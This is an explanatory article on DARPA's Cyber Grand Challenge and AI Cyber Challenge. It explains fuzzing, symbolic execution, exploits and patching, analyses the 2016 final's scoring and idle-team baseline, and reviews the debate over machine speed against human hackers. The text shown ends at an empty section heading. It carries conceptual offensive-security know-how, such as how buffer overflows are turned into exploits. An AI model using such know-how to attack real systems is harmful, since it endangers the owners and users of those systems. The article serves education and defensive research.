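# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge: what they show about machine speed against skilled human hackers

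## What the contests were meant to test

DARPA, the US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research, ran two public contests in automated computer security, the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Each team entered a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches software flaws with no human help during the contest. Seven systems competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas in August 2016, and Mayhem won. Mayhem then played human teams at the hacker convention DEF CON and finished last. AIxCC ran from 2023 to 2025. Its teams built their systems around language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and ran them on real open-source software.

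Both contests bear on the broader question of when a machine's speed lets it beat skilled people who also have good tools. The answer depends on what the machines had to do, and describing that requires a few technical terms.

### A flaw, a proof and a patch

A theatre's cloakroom might run on a small program that receives a ticket number and a name from a visitor's phone and stores the name in a stretch of memory with room for 20 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, a name of 300 characters runs past the end of that space and overwrites whatever lies beyond it, which may include the address of the next instruction the computer will carry out. The missing check is a flaw that can go unnoticed for years, since few people have names that long.

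If the 300 characters crash the program, they are a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that demonstrates a flaw by making the program fail, or leak or lose control of data, in a way a referee can check. A more careful attacker would put a chosen address into the overflowing text so that the computer runs the attacker's own instructions. This kind of input is called an exploit.

A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw and should leave everything else working. In the cloakroom program, one line that refuses any name over 20 characters would be enough. But a patch is easy to get wrong. One that refuses every name removes the flaw but makes the program useless, and one that refuses only the particular name used in the proof still lets other long names trigger the flaw.

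One way to find the flaw is fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer would break the cloakroom program almost at once, because any long name triggers the flaw. But suppose the program first triples the ticket number, adds 7, and reads the name only if the result is 3,000,001. A 32-bit ticket number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and exactly one of them passes this check. A fuzzer guessing blindly at 1,000 inputs a second would need about 50 days to try them all.

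Symbolic execution uses algebra to get past this obstacle. It treats the program's inputs as unknowns and solves equations for the values that reach a chosen part of the code. From 3x + 7 = 3,000,001 it obtains x = 999,998, and the long name can then follow. However, every yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so thirty decisions in a row can produce more than a billion routes. Mayhem's makers, quoted in Defense One (2016), combined the two methods because their fuzzer found shallow bugs quickly but failed on complex cases, while their symbolic engine reached deep into a program but was not always fast enough to explore every path.

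People practise the same skills in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs). In a puzzle contest, teams score points by solving separate security tasks. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team defends its own copy of the same running programs while attacking the other teams' copies. Solving a problem early matters more in attack-and-defence contests. A team that finds a flaw an hour before its rivals has an hour to exploit every team that has not yet patched it, whereas a puzzle usually earns about as many points late in the contest as it does early on.

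### Why DARPA wanted machines in the defence

In 2016 people did nearly all of this work by hand. Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager who launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, told reporters that the response to unknown flaws was "entirely manual" (Pellerin, 2016). According to the same article, intruders could exploit an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone else discovered it, and software vendors then took a median of about 24 days to patch it.

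Adding an average to a median gives only an approximate total, but roughly nine-tenths of the delay came before the defenders knew that there was anything to fix. Halving the time it took to write patches would have saved twelve days, whereas finding the flaws sooner could have saved most of a year. If anything, the 312 days understate the problem, since the figure can cover only flaws that somebody eventually caught. DARPA, in *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), described bug hunting as "effectively artisanal" and gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Heartbleed remained in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014, by which time it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft.

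DARPA's stated aim, on its programme page *Cyber Grand Challenge*, was automated defence against attacks "as fast as they are launched". In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, spoke of breaking out of the "reactive patch cycle", in which defenders act only after attackers do. A system that hunts for flaws continuously might act first.

After the contest's first year, Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, wrote in *Machine vs. Machine* that the first generation of machines would be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend production networks, just as the driverless vehicles in DARPA's 2004 desert race had not been ready for the highway. Mayhem's last place at DEF CON roughly matched this forecast. Walker wanted a league in which the prototypes could compete against each other. The machines also worked on a simplified version of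 everyday code, and DARPA officials told the U.S. Department of Defense news service that the event was a big step but not an answer to all cybersecurity problems.

Neither contest tested how long it takes to get a finished patch onto customers' machines. CyberScoop reported that systems in the 2025 AIxCC final took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, compared with 24 days. But a vendor still has to test a patch against its customers' needs and release it, and the customers then have to install it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) was written just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in major software and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. By then, attackers as well as defenders could find flaws quickly. Schneier and Raghavan warned that many older systems, such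 as those in banking and air travel, would not get patches as fast as they needed them, and thought a few years of constant hacks possible.

### What "machine speed" can mean

The phrase covers three advantages that need not come together: reacting sooner, trying more things in parallel, and working without rest.

Reacting sooner matters when an opponent is acting too. A program that spots and blocks an attack within seconds does what no analyst reading the same traffic can. People can gain some of this speed by writing scripts in advance, but only for situations they foresee, not for decisions that need thought on the spot.

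A machine's ability to work without rest matters more on longer jobs. It can work all 168 hours of a week, roughly four times the 40 or so that one employee normally works. A team working in shifts closes much of that gap, and in a ten-hour contest there is hardly any gap. Human hackers have also long left fuzzers running overnight.

The value of parallel attempts depends heavily on the task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table illustrates this formula with numbers that do not come from any contest.

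| Attempts | 2% chance each | 0.1% chance each | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0% |

A system that fails 98 times out of 100 will probably fail on a single try, but it will probably succeed at least once in a hundred independent tries. More attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero. If reaching the cloakroom flaw required a step that a system couldn't carry out, a million copies of that system would all fail.

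Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the chance of success, because copies of one program share its blind spots. If one copy fails to find a flaw, the next is more likely to fail too. Suppose a system has a 4% chance per attempt on half of all flaws and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 2%, but a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen flaw have only about a 49% chance of success, compared with 87% if every attempt had an independent 2% chance. More attempts cannot raise it above 50%. Two systems with the same success rate on single attempts can therefore have very different success rates over many attempts.

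The formula also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy for a proof of vulnerability, because one can run the input and see whether the program crashes. It is harder for a patch, because tests can confirm that the crash is gone but can't show that the rest of the program still works except where tests cover it. A hundred candidate patches of unknown quality may leave an engineer with more work than one good patch would. Running many attempts in parallel will therefore probably help more with finding flaws than with repairing them.

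### The dispute over the human baseline

Researchers who disagree about the future of AI also disagree about whom a machine should have to beat. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power to technology, because human ability has grown enormously since prehistory while human biology has barely changed. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI surpasses such people. They concede that humans are slow, and that in chess this matters so much that a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that most tasks do not require fast reactions or long high-speed calculation, and that when one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool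 for the fast part and stay in charge of the whole.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It mainly argues that nothing justifies putting the limit of performance at the human level. People with more talent or better methods keep breaking records in every field, so what today's best team can do with today's tools is only the current record. Near the end, the reply adds that even if AI never surpassed the brightest humans, it would be "operating many times faster than us and mass-produceable at will". Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from the same group had already applied this idea to hacking in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario in which an AI slightly worse than the best human hackers still gives its owners a critical advantage, because thousands of copies hunt for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.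 A better fuzzer makes an analyst more productive but does not let one analyst do the work of a thousand. The group's argument seems to depend on tools having this limit, though the group never says so outright.

A person using AI can also direct a thousand copies of it, so the comparison with AI working alone depends on whether that person's judgement helps more than the delay hurts. The answer could easily differ between tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they noted that better AI can improve the performance of both AI alone and people using it. They ask whether a task resembles chess, where a great deal of computation gives AI a decisive speed advantage. They had predicted that forecasting political events would not. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, has since argued in Astral Codex Ten's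 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI forecasters are overtaking the best human ones, so it may be harder to tell which tasks resemble chess than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

Hacking seems to combine tasks that resemble chess with tasks that don't. Searching for an input that crashes a program is a lot like chess, because there are a huge number of possibilities and each can be checked quickly and with certainty. Deciding whether a patch will cause problems for a customer, or predicting what a rival team will do, is much less like chess. The AI Futures side also doesn't treat speed as a simple multiplier. In *AI 2027*, a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its research goes only about four times faster because other steps hold it up.

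The two camps later found that they agreed on more than they had expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), they wrote that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but disagreed about its size. A hacking contest is also a benchmark, with clear rules and automatic scoring, so a machine's victory in one would change the views of Kokotajlo's side more than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to see systems tested with professionals in realistic conditions.

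### What a fair test needs

A contest can inform this dispute only if both sides do the same tasks in the same form. A system built for simplified code has an easier job than a person who must deal with an ordinary computer, and people who have played one kind of game for years will do badly at first when they switch to another.

Machines and human players also need the same time limit, which is simple to set during play but harder to apply to preparation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the eight-member team behind Mayhem spent two years building it, so the machine relied on a lot of human skill even though nobody touched it during the contest. Human players also bring years of training. Organisers can report both kinds of preparation, although nobody can make them equal.

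A score can't distinguish a good system from a large budget unless the cost is also known. By the arithmetic above, a method that succeeds in 2% of attempts can reach 87% with a hundred attempts, at a hundred times the price. A human team's wages and hours have to be counted too.

A contest between AI and people should let both sides use their tools. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares testing a tool-using AI without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write, and argues that people used as the benchmark should also have their characteristic tools. In 2016 those tools were fuzzers, debuggers and home-made scripts. Ten years later, a skilled team also ordinarily uses AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task. A headline about AI against humans may therefore describe AI alone against people using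 AI, so readers need to check which tools the people had.

The last requirement is a do-nothing baseline, which is the score a team would get by connecting to the game and never acting. It matters most in attack-and-defence contests, where teams often earn points just because their programs are still running. In an invented game of ten rounds, a team earns 100 points for each round in which its program works and loses 30 for each round in which a rival breaks in. An idle team whose program works in every round, but whose rivals break in during four of them, scores 880. A machine that scores 900 has gained 20 points by acting, and one that scores 850 because its own patches broke the program it was defending would have scored more by staying idle.

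## How the 2016 machines found, exploited and patched flaws

Every program in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. A program uses system calls to have the operating system do things it can't do alone, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. They let a program stop, send, receive and wait for data, reserve and release memory, and obtain random numbers. DECREE had no file system, so a program couldn't save data from one run to the next.

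DECREE's small number of system calls made symbolic execution easier. Symbolic execution works out what each instruction in a program does to unknown inputs, and at every system call it needs a description of what the operating system might return. If a program opens a file, for instance, the file may be missing, empty or enormous. Programmers write these descriptions by hand, one call at a time. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Mechanical Phish* that DECREE removed much of this tedious work. They belonged to Shellphish, a hacking team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose system, also called Mechanical Phish, was one of the seven finalists. In an earlier account, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) reported that many members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest "possible with humanity's current level of technology".

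DECREE also made runs repeatable. Once Shellphish set the random-number call to return the same values every time, two runs with the same input behaved identically. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by a member of the team behind the finalist Xandra, mentions that DECREE was also safer, because a system built to attack DECREE programs would have been useless if it had escaped.

The programs were more realistic than the operating system. The machines received only compiled machine code, without the source code, and DARPA modelled one program on the software that a real computer worm, SQL Slammer, had attacked. But most programs in the qualifying round were small compared with a word processor or a browser, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. Their developers had also compiled nearly all of them without the usual optimisations, which made the machine code easier to analyse.

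### Searching for a crash

Mechanical Phish is the best documented of the finalists because Shellphish published its code and described it at length. Its search tool, Driller, combined a free fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) with angr, the laboratory's own symbolic execution engine. AFL records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and changes them further.

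*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) traces the tool's search of one program from the qualifying round. The program reads a description of an electrical circuit and builds a model of it. The user must first send a number to select a mode, either 13,980 to build a circuit or 809,110 to examine one. AFL reached 58 blocks of code (a block is a run of instructions without a branch) and then stalled, because it had almost no chance of guessing either number. Driller passed AFL's inputs to angr, which solved for both. AFL continued until another check stopped it. After angr solved that one too, AFL found 271 more blocks, which read the circuit description. The circuit's components also needed exact codes, which angr found in a third round, making another 74 blocks reachable. AFL then varied the rest of the input until it triggered a flaw and the program crashed. The whole search took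 about two and a quarter hours.

More computers could have replaced only a little of this algebra. GrammaTech put Xandra's speed at 1.8 million fuzzing operations a second. If each operation tests one input, Xandra could try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number in about 40 minutes, provided it did nothing else. But up to 30 programs could be in play at once, so doing this for a single check in each program would take up to 20 hours, about twice the length of the final. Trying every value of a 64-bit number would take all of Xandra's computers more than 300,000 years.

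Symbolic execution could not do the whole search either, because the number of possible routes doubles at each yes-or-no decision, a problem called path explosion. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters and reaches its flaw only if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each character may or may not be a B, so a symbolic executor has 2¹⁰⁰ routes to explore, or about 10³⁰. AFL records how often the test for a B succeeds but not where the Bs are, which leaves only 101 cases.

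Suppose the same program also requires one particular 32-bit number after the 100 characters. AFL can find 25 Bs but not the number. Driller has angr retrace AFL's input with every byte fixed, so each decision can go only one way and there is a single route to follow. At each decision, Driller checks whether any earlier input has taken the other branch. If none has, it lifts the restriction on the bytes and solves for an input that follows the same route up to that point and then takes the other branch. A route with *n* decisions therefore produces at most *n* problems to solve, instead of 2ⁿ routes to explore.

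This keeps path explosion under control, but angr mostly explores branches off paths that AFL has already found, and each trace is slow. In their experiments, Stephens and colleagues stopped any trace that ran for more than an hour.

The researchers tested Driller, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, on 126 programs from the qualifying round, with up to 24 hours for each. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller crashed 77. The top-scoring team in the qualifying round had also crashed 77, although the researchers note that they had more time to prepare and could refine their tool along the way.

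Ordinary fuzzing found most of the crashes, and symbolic execution added nine. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and angr produced new inputs for only 13 of them. In those 13, the few checks that angr solved let AFL reach much more code. AFL's first run found about 28% of the block-to-block steps that Driller eventually found, angr found 15%, and AFL's later runs, starting from angr's inputs, found the remaining 57%.

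### Mayhem and Xandra

Mayhem reached the same combination, starting from symbolic execution. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) describes the original research version, a symbolic executor designed at Carnegie Mellon to find exploitable flaws in compiled programs and supply a working exploit with every report. Brooks (2017) explains in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* that an executor following every route at once can run out of memory, while one following a single route at a time keeps repeating work. The research version of Mayhem combined the two approaches. It also ran as much of the program as it could at normal speed and analysed symbolically only the instructions that the user's input could affect.

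The researchers behind Mayhem founded ForAllSecure to develop the system further. Its engineers prepared for the contest by working especially on the symbolic executor, according to the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. By the final, the executor and a fuzzer were passing inputs back and forth. David Brumley, who led ForAllSecure, reported that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Brumley (2018) adds in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the symbolic executor often reached a promising part of a program and handed over to the fuzzer, which found the bug.

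Mayhem's 33% can't be compared directly with Driller's nine crashes out of 77. Mayhem's figure is based on which tool made the last step, while Driller's counts the crashes that would have been missed without symbolic execution. A comparable number for Mayhem would require running it again with the symbolic executor switched off.

Xandra paired AFL with a symbolic executor called Grace. According to GrammaTech, its first inputs came from recordings of ordinary use of the programs, which DARPA gave the machines during the final. These could soon run to thousands of files for each program, so Xandra used a copy of AFL to discard any recording that reached no new code. This filter had trouble with programs that issue a random login code, because a recorded code is wrong the next time the program runs and every recording then ends in the same error message. GrammaTech's engineers therefore added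 a step that looked for a value the user had repeated back to the program and replaced it with the new one. Mechanical Phish also started from the recordings, so neither machine had to work out from scratch how people normally used a program.

Team Shellphish wrote that all the finalists used the fuzzer AFL, which may be a slight overstatement. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) reports that the bug-finding system used by the finalist Deep Red had its own fuzzer. Still, nearly every team paired fast guessing with slow solving.

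### From a crash to a proof

Crashing a program was enough in the qualifying round, but the final required proof of a break-in. Human players usually provide this by copying a secret file. DECREE had no files, so the referee accepted two other kinds of proof.

An attacking system could prove that it had exploited a flaw in two ways. The first was to crash the program while controlling two registers, which are small stores inside the processor. One had to be the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The system had to make at least 20 bits of each register match values agreed with the referee in advance, and the odds of matching 40 bits by luck are about one in a trillion. The second way was to leak four consecutive bytes from a 4,096-byte area of memory that held random data.

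To get from a crash to a proof, Mechanical Phish only had to find out which parts of the crash the input controlled, not what the programmer had done wrong. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a function that greets a visitor by name and has the same flaw as the cloakroom program. Once the fuzzer has crashed it, a tool called Rex retraces the crash, treating the input characters as unknowns, and finds that characters 21 to 24 have replaced the address at which the program should continue. Mechanical Phish can then solve an equation to choose that address.

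Rex tried a list of exploitation methods in turn. A second tool changed one byte of the input at a time and watched which registers changed. It was faster than Rex but failed if, for example, the program multiplied the input before using it. Some flaws leak data without a crash, so a third tool checked whether anything the program sent out had come from the secret area. It treated only this area as unknown, which kept its calculations short.

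The list of methods was also the system's main weakness in attack. The team had written methods for the four types of crash it expected. A human attacker often uses a program's ordinary functions to arrange its memory before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish couldn't go back and do this, so it relied on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with the memory already arranged. If the fuzzer didn't find one, more computing power would not have helped Rex.

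Mayhem, too, turned only a small share of the flaws it found into exploits. Brumley reports that in one study it examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. It produced exploits that would open a command line for 250 of them, or fewer than 2%.

### Patching by hardening

Mechanical Phish's patching tool, Patcherex, added the same general protections to every program and did not use the crashes that the rest of the system found. The team had also planned patches for specific flaws, but it was short of people and worried about replacing programs too often, since each replacement took the program out of service for a round.

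One protection would have defended the greeting function. Whenever a function starts, the patched program combines the function's return address with a random number, then reverses the operation just before using the address. A long name still overwrites the address, but the reversal turns the attacker's chosen value into an unpredictable one. Another protection stopped programs from sending any four consecutive bytes of the secret area, which blocked the second kind of proof regardless of the flaw.

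Neither change repairs the program, so an overlong name could still crash the greeting function. Patcherex made flaws harder to exploit, which was enough in a contest that counted only two kinds of exploit. This might well protect a real server from a takeover, but not from someone who only wanted to shut it down.

The qualifying round had rewarded a different kind of patch, because any crash counted against a team. Shellphish inserted checks that made a program exit quietly when it was about to crash. At least one other qualifying team replaced each crashing instruction with an exit and earned defence points. On a real server, exiting early would often do as much harm as crashing.

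A patched program also lost points if it used over 5% more running time or memory than the original. Patcherex saved time by cleaning up inefficient machine code in the original programs, and Team Shellphish found that this often cancelled the protections' overhead entirely. The finalists could download one another's patched programs, so Patcherex also added obstacles to analysis. One was an instruction that froze QEMU, a common tool for running a program inside a simulated computer. The instruction also froze the organisers' live display of the final.

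Mayhem hardened each program in a general way, and when it found a bug, it added safety checks to that part of the code. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) shows that Xandra also combined general defences with patches for individual flaws.

The systems also differed in how they tested patches, and Mayhem's method was safer. Mayhem generated test cases from each original program and replayed them on the patched version to compare behaviour and speed. Mechanical Phish only checked that a patched program did not crash on a few very short inputs. Its team had seen almost no broken programs in earlier trials and had found its own speed measurements too unreliable to use.

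### Running without help

DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. The final was due to last about ten hours, and nobody could touch the machines during it, so a fault that an engineer would normally fix in a minute could have ended a team's contest.

Shellphish built Mechanical Phish from small components that communicated only through a central database. A scheduler examined the state of the game, gave every possible job a priority and started the most important ones until the servers were full. Exploiting an unreliable crash, for example, got a lower priority than exploiting a reliable one. If a more urgent job came up, the scheduler stopped less important ones. Xandra's team divided its resources more simply, with 80% for attack, 10% for defence and 10% for management, according to Davidson.

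Because the components stored nothing themselves, a failure did little harm. Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many computers, restarted any essential component that stopped, on another server if necessary. Losing the database would have been far worse, so Shellphish kept five copies on five machines, with a monitor to switch to a spare if the main copy failed. In the team's tests, Mechanical Phish kept exploiting and patching with up to two-thirds of its servers down.

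The teams had few chances to test against DARPA's real game server. The server connected to their systems at unannounced times for about half an hour, long enough to reveal basic errors but not faults that took hours to develop. One session began while Shellphish's database was offline, so the students started the components by hand and tracked the data on a sheet of paper.

### What people had decided beforehand

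Mechanical Phish contained about 100,000 lines of the team's own code, much of which encoded human judgements about hacking. The most basic judgement was what to count as a flaw. Shellphish (2016) stated in slides for a DEF CON talk that automated analysis "can only detect the vulnerabilities that are modeled", which in the final meant crashes and leaks from the secret area. Mechanical Phish would not have detected a flaw that let anyone log in to a program as its administrator without a password.

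Brumley makes the same point about Mayhem using timing attacks, in which the time a program takes to answer reveals something about a secret. A person had to invent that kind of attack, but a machine programmed to look for it can check far more software than people could. The machine's speed does little to reveal new kinds of flaw.

Other judgements were rules of thumb. Patcherex did not add return-address protection to any function called by more than five others, on the assumption that such functions were standard utilities and unlikely to contain bugs. The assumption is probably right most of the time, and skipping these functions kept programs fast. Shellphish also decided in advance when to patch. It expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so it had Mechanical Phish patch every program early, waiting one round if it had an exploit ready to use first. The estimate proved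 wrong, but Mechanical Phish could not drop the policy as a human team could have.

Team Shellphish called its system "a glorified research prototype" that could handle Linux programs only if they used a very limited number of system calls. Most of the work still needed for everyday use was describing how other operating systems behave, which DECREE had made unnecessary in the contest. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also doubted that their main patching method would work on large programs, where it is harder to tell instructions from data.

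Goodman and Dinaburg met the same obstacle, but instead of extending their system to Linux, they rebuilt Linux programs to run on DECREE. This required the source code and considerable manual work on each program, and it ruled out software that needed features such as a graphical display. Mayhem's results on Debian show that symbolic execution could work on Linux programs. But people first had to engineer support for each new environment, which the contest had not required the machines to do themselves.

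## The 2016 final: seven machines against each other

The Cyber Grand Challenge final took place at a Las Vegas hotel on 4 August 2016, in front of about 5,000 people. Seven machines competed at attack and defence without human help. The contest lasted nine hours and twelve minutes, according to the start and end times in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's programs and results.

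The organisers divided the game into 96 rounds of a little under six minutes each. (Some accounts give the number as 95, because the first was round 0.) They introduced 82 new programs over the day, some of them made up of several smaller programs working together, and kept each in play for at least 15 rounds. Each machine usually managed about 15 programs at once. In every round the organisers ran up to 1,050 tests on each program to check that it still worked, and they mixed the rivals' attacks in with these tests. A machine monitoring its own traffic therefore had to distinguish the attacks from the tests.

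### How the scoring worked

A team's score for one program in one round was

availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules* how they designed this formula. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke some of the program's functions or made it too slow or too large. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the team's exploit worked against. The designers multiplied the three terms so that a team could not win by being good at only one of them.

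If a machine's copy of a program works perfectly, nobody breaks into it, and the machine's own exploit works against two of its six rivals, the machine scores 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100, or about 267 points. An exploit that works against all six raises the score to the maximum of 400. A team that does not change the program and attacks nobody gets 200 points if no rival has a working exploit and 100 if one does. An exploit therefore adds at most 33 points for each rival it works against, while a single successful attack halves the victim's score for that program.

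Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and the team scored nothing for that program during the round. Price and colleagues wanted rivals to have time to download each patch and look for weaknesses before it went live, so that a defence could not rely on secrecy. They also wanted to discourage teams from constantly replacing their programs, since real customers rarely tolerate downtime.

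Each patch therefore lost a team a round of points for that program. A safe program earned 200 points a round and an exploited one earned 100, so a patch made in advance had to block an exploit for two rounds to make up the loss. If a rival was already breaking in, the offline round lost only 100 points and the patch broke even after one round. A team that was itself attacking successfully lost more, up to 400 points. It was usually better to wait for an attack before patching, provided the machine could tell that one had succeeded.

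The teams had to plan without knowing all of this. Team Shellphish complained that DARPA had not disclosed how it would penalise slow patches. Even the broadcast of the final showed two contradictory formulas.

### The score for doing nothing

Mayhem won by about 8,000 points and earned its builders $2 million. Xandra's team received $1 million for second place, and Mechanical Phish's team received $750,000 for third, which DARPA did not confirm until 7 August (DARPA, 2016). In the table, a flag is one successful exploit against one rival in one round.

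| Machine (team) | Final score | Flags captured | Programs it exploited | Own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
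| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

A team that did nothing would have outscored five of the seven machines. A security researcher writing as fuzyll (2016), who had played a small part in an employer's contest effort before the qualifying round, calculated from DARPA's raw data that such a team would have scored 258,500. Shellphish's own calculation gave 255,678. Either score would have taken third place and $750,000. Mayhem beat fuzyll's figure by only about 4.5%.

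Mayhem also scored only 47% of the 568,800 points that fuzyll gives for perfect play, but perfect play would require six helpless rivals and no time offline for patches. A more useful comparison is with a team that attacked nobody and that nobody broke into, which by the same arithmetic would have scored 284,400, more than Mayhem did. Mayhem lost more points to break-ins, downtime and imperfect patches than it gained by attacking.

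The idle score was high because successful attacks were rare. The game had 1,422 pairings of a program with a round, and fuzyll's total implies that at least one machine had a working exploit in only 259 of them, or 18%. Price and colleagues report that the machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs.

Neither estimate is exact. fuzyll counted an exploit against the idle team in any round where it worked against at least one machine. But an exploit might have failed against every rival because they had all patched the program, and still have worked against a team that never patched. Counting those cases would lower the idle score. The calculation also depends on the organisers' scoring being accurate. Shellphish made a harsher assumption, that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle team would lose points on it in every later round.

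Shellphish notes that teams may also have held back exploits that no longer had a target. It doubts this was common, because Mayhem patched only ten programs, so most exploits would have had at least one unpatched copy to attack. This also makes fuzyll's first problem less serious. Still, Shellphish's idle team finished only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, and 13 more successful break-ins would have dropped it to fourth. The idle team's exact place is uncertain, but it would clearly have competed with most of the machines.

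The rules may be to blame for this. In the qualifying round, the organisers tested every patch against exploits written by the people who wrote the programs, and a team that did nothing scored zero. They dropped these tests for the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, which would soon make the prepared exploits useless. Price and colleagues now think that keeping the tests might have encouraged more defence and better shown the machines' ability to patch.

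Despite publishing the embarrassing idle score, fuzyll defends the design. DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to both prove it and fix it, and without prepared exploits, only a machine that could do both would score consistently. In fuzyll's view, the idle score was high because the problem was hard and the machines were incomplete. The scoring supports this view, since an idle team would have scored only 142,200 if the machines had exploited every program in every round. But Price and colleagues are also right that the final was a poor test of patches, because on the 62 programs that nobody exploited, a good patch could earn no more than leaving the program alone.

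### Mayhem won while broken

Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, about halfway through the game, although TechBeacon described a late recovery. According to fuzyll, Mayhem was taking too long to receive data and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds.

The round-by-round scores show that this hurt Mayhem very little. Mayhem was 11,814 points ahead of fuzyll's idle team after round 49 and finished 11,542 ahead, so it built its whole advantage in the first half and then scored almost exactly what an idle team would have. From round 71 to round 94, the two scores were identical in every round.

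Mayhem broke down and stopped attacking with 46 rounds left. Only one of its six rivals, Xandra, outscored it over those rounds, by just 1,538 points, and the other five would have scored more if they had broken down in the same way.

Business Insider suggested that Mayhem kept its lead because the later programs were hard for everyone, and the data support this. In rounds 11 to 23, at least one competitor had a working exploit for five to seven of the programs in play. After round 49, that number never exceeded four. If Mayhem had broken down in round 10, it would probably have lost.

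Shellphish thinks Mayhem might have dominated the final if it had not broken down, and the first-half results partly support this. Mayhem exploited ten programs in that time, compared with six for Mechanical Phish, though Mechanical Phish captured more flags (206 against 185). But Mayhem's lead over the idle team had nearly stopped growing before the breakdown, rising by less than 500 points between rounds 27 and 49, because there was little left that any machine could exploit.

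### Speed in attack

Xandra captured more flags per exploited program than any other machine. It exploited only four programs but captured 214 flags, about 53 per program, compared with 27 for Mechanical Phish and 17 for Mayhem. GrammaTech, whose engineers helped to build Xandra, called Xandra's offence average overall but said that when it found an exploit, it found it very quickly. An exploit ready in a program's second round can earn points for the rest of that program's time in play, as long as rivals fail to patch the flaw. An exploit for a harder flaw that arrives ten rounds later may earn less than half as much.

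But speed could not make up for having few exploits. *Xandra*, a paper by the machine's builders, ranks Xandra fourth at proving flaws, first at preventing exploits and second at keeping its programs working. The machine came second overall mainly because it defended well without doing much damage to its own programs.

Attempts carried no penalty, so some machines made a great many. A team could launch up to ten attacks per round at each rival's copy of each program, and one machine guessed at the secret data when it had no proper exploit. Price and colleagues report that it once guessed correctly. The chance of matching any four consecutive bytes in the secret area was about one in a million per guess. Even a machine that guessed with every permitted attack, about 85,000 over the day, would have had only an 8% chance of guessing correctly even once. On at least two occasions, this machine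 also replaced a working exploit with a guess and stopped scoring.

Another team wrote exploits that captured the flag and then ran an endless loop on the victim's computer, slowing down all its other programs. A third put a fake flaw in most of its patches. Analysis tools would find the flaw, but the program could never reach it on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. People had devised these tricks in advance with their opponents in mind. The machines carried them out but could not invent new ones in response during the final.

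### What patching cost Mechanical Phish

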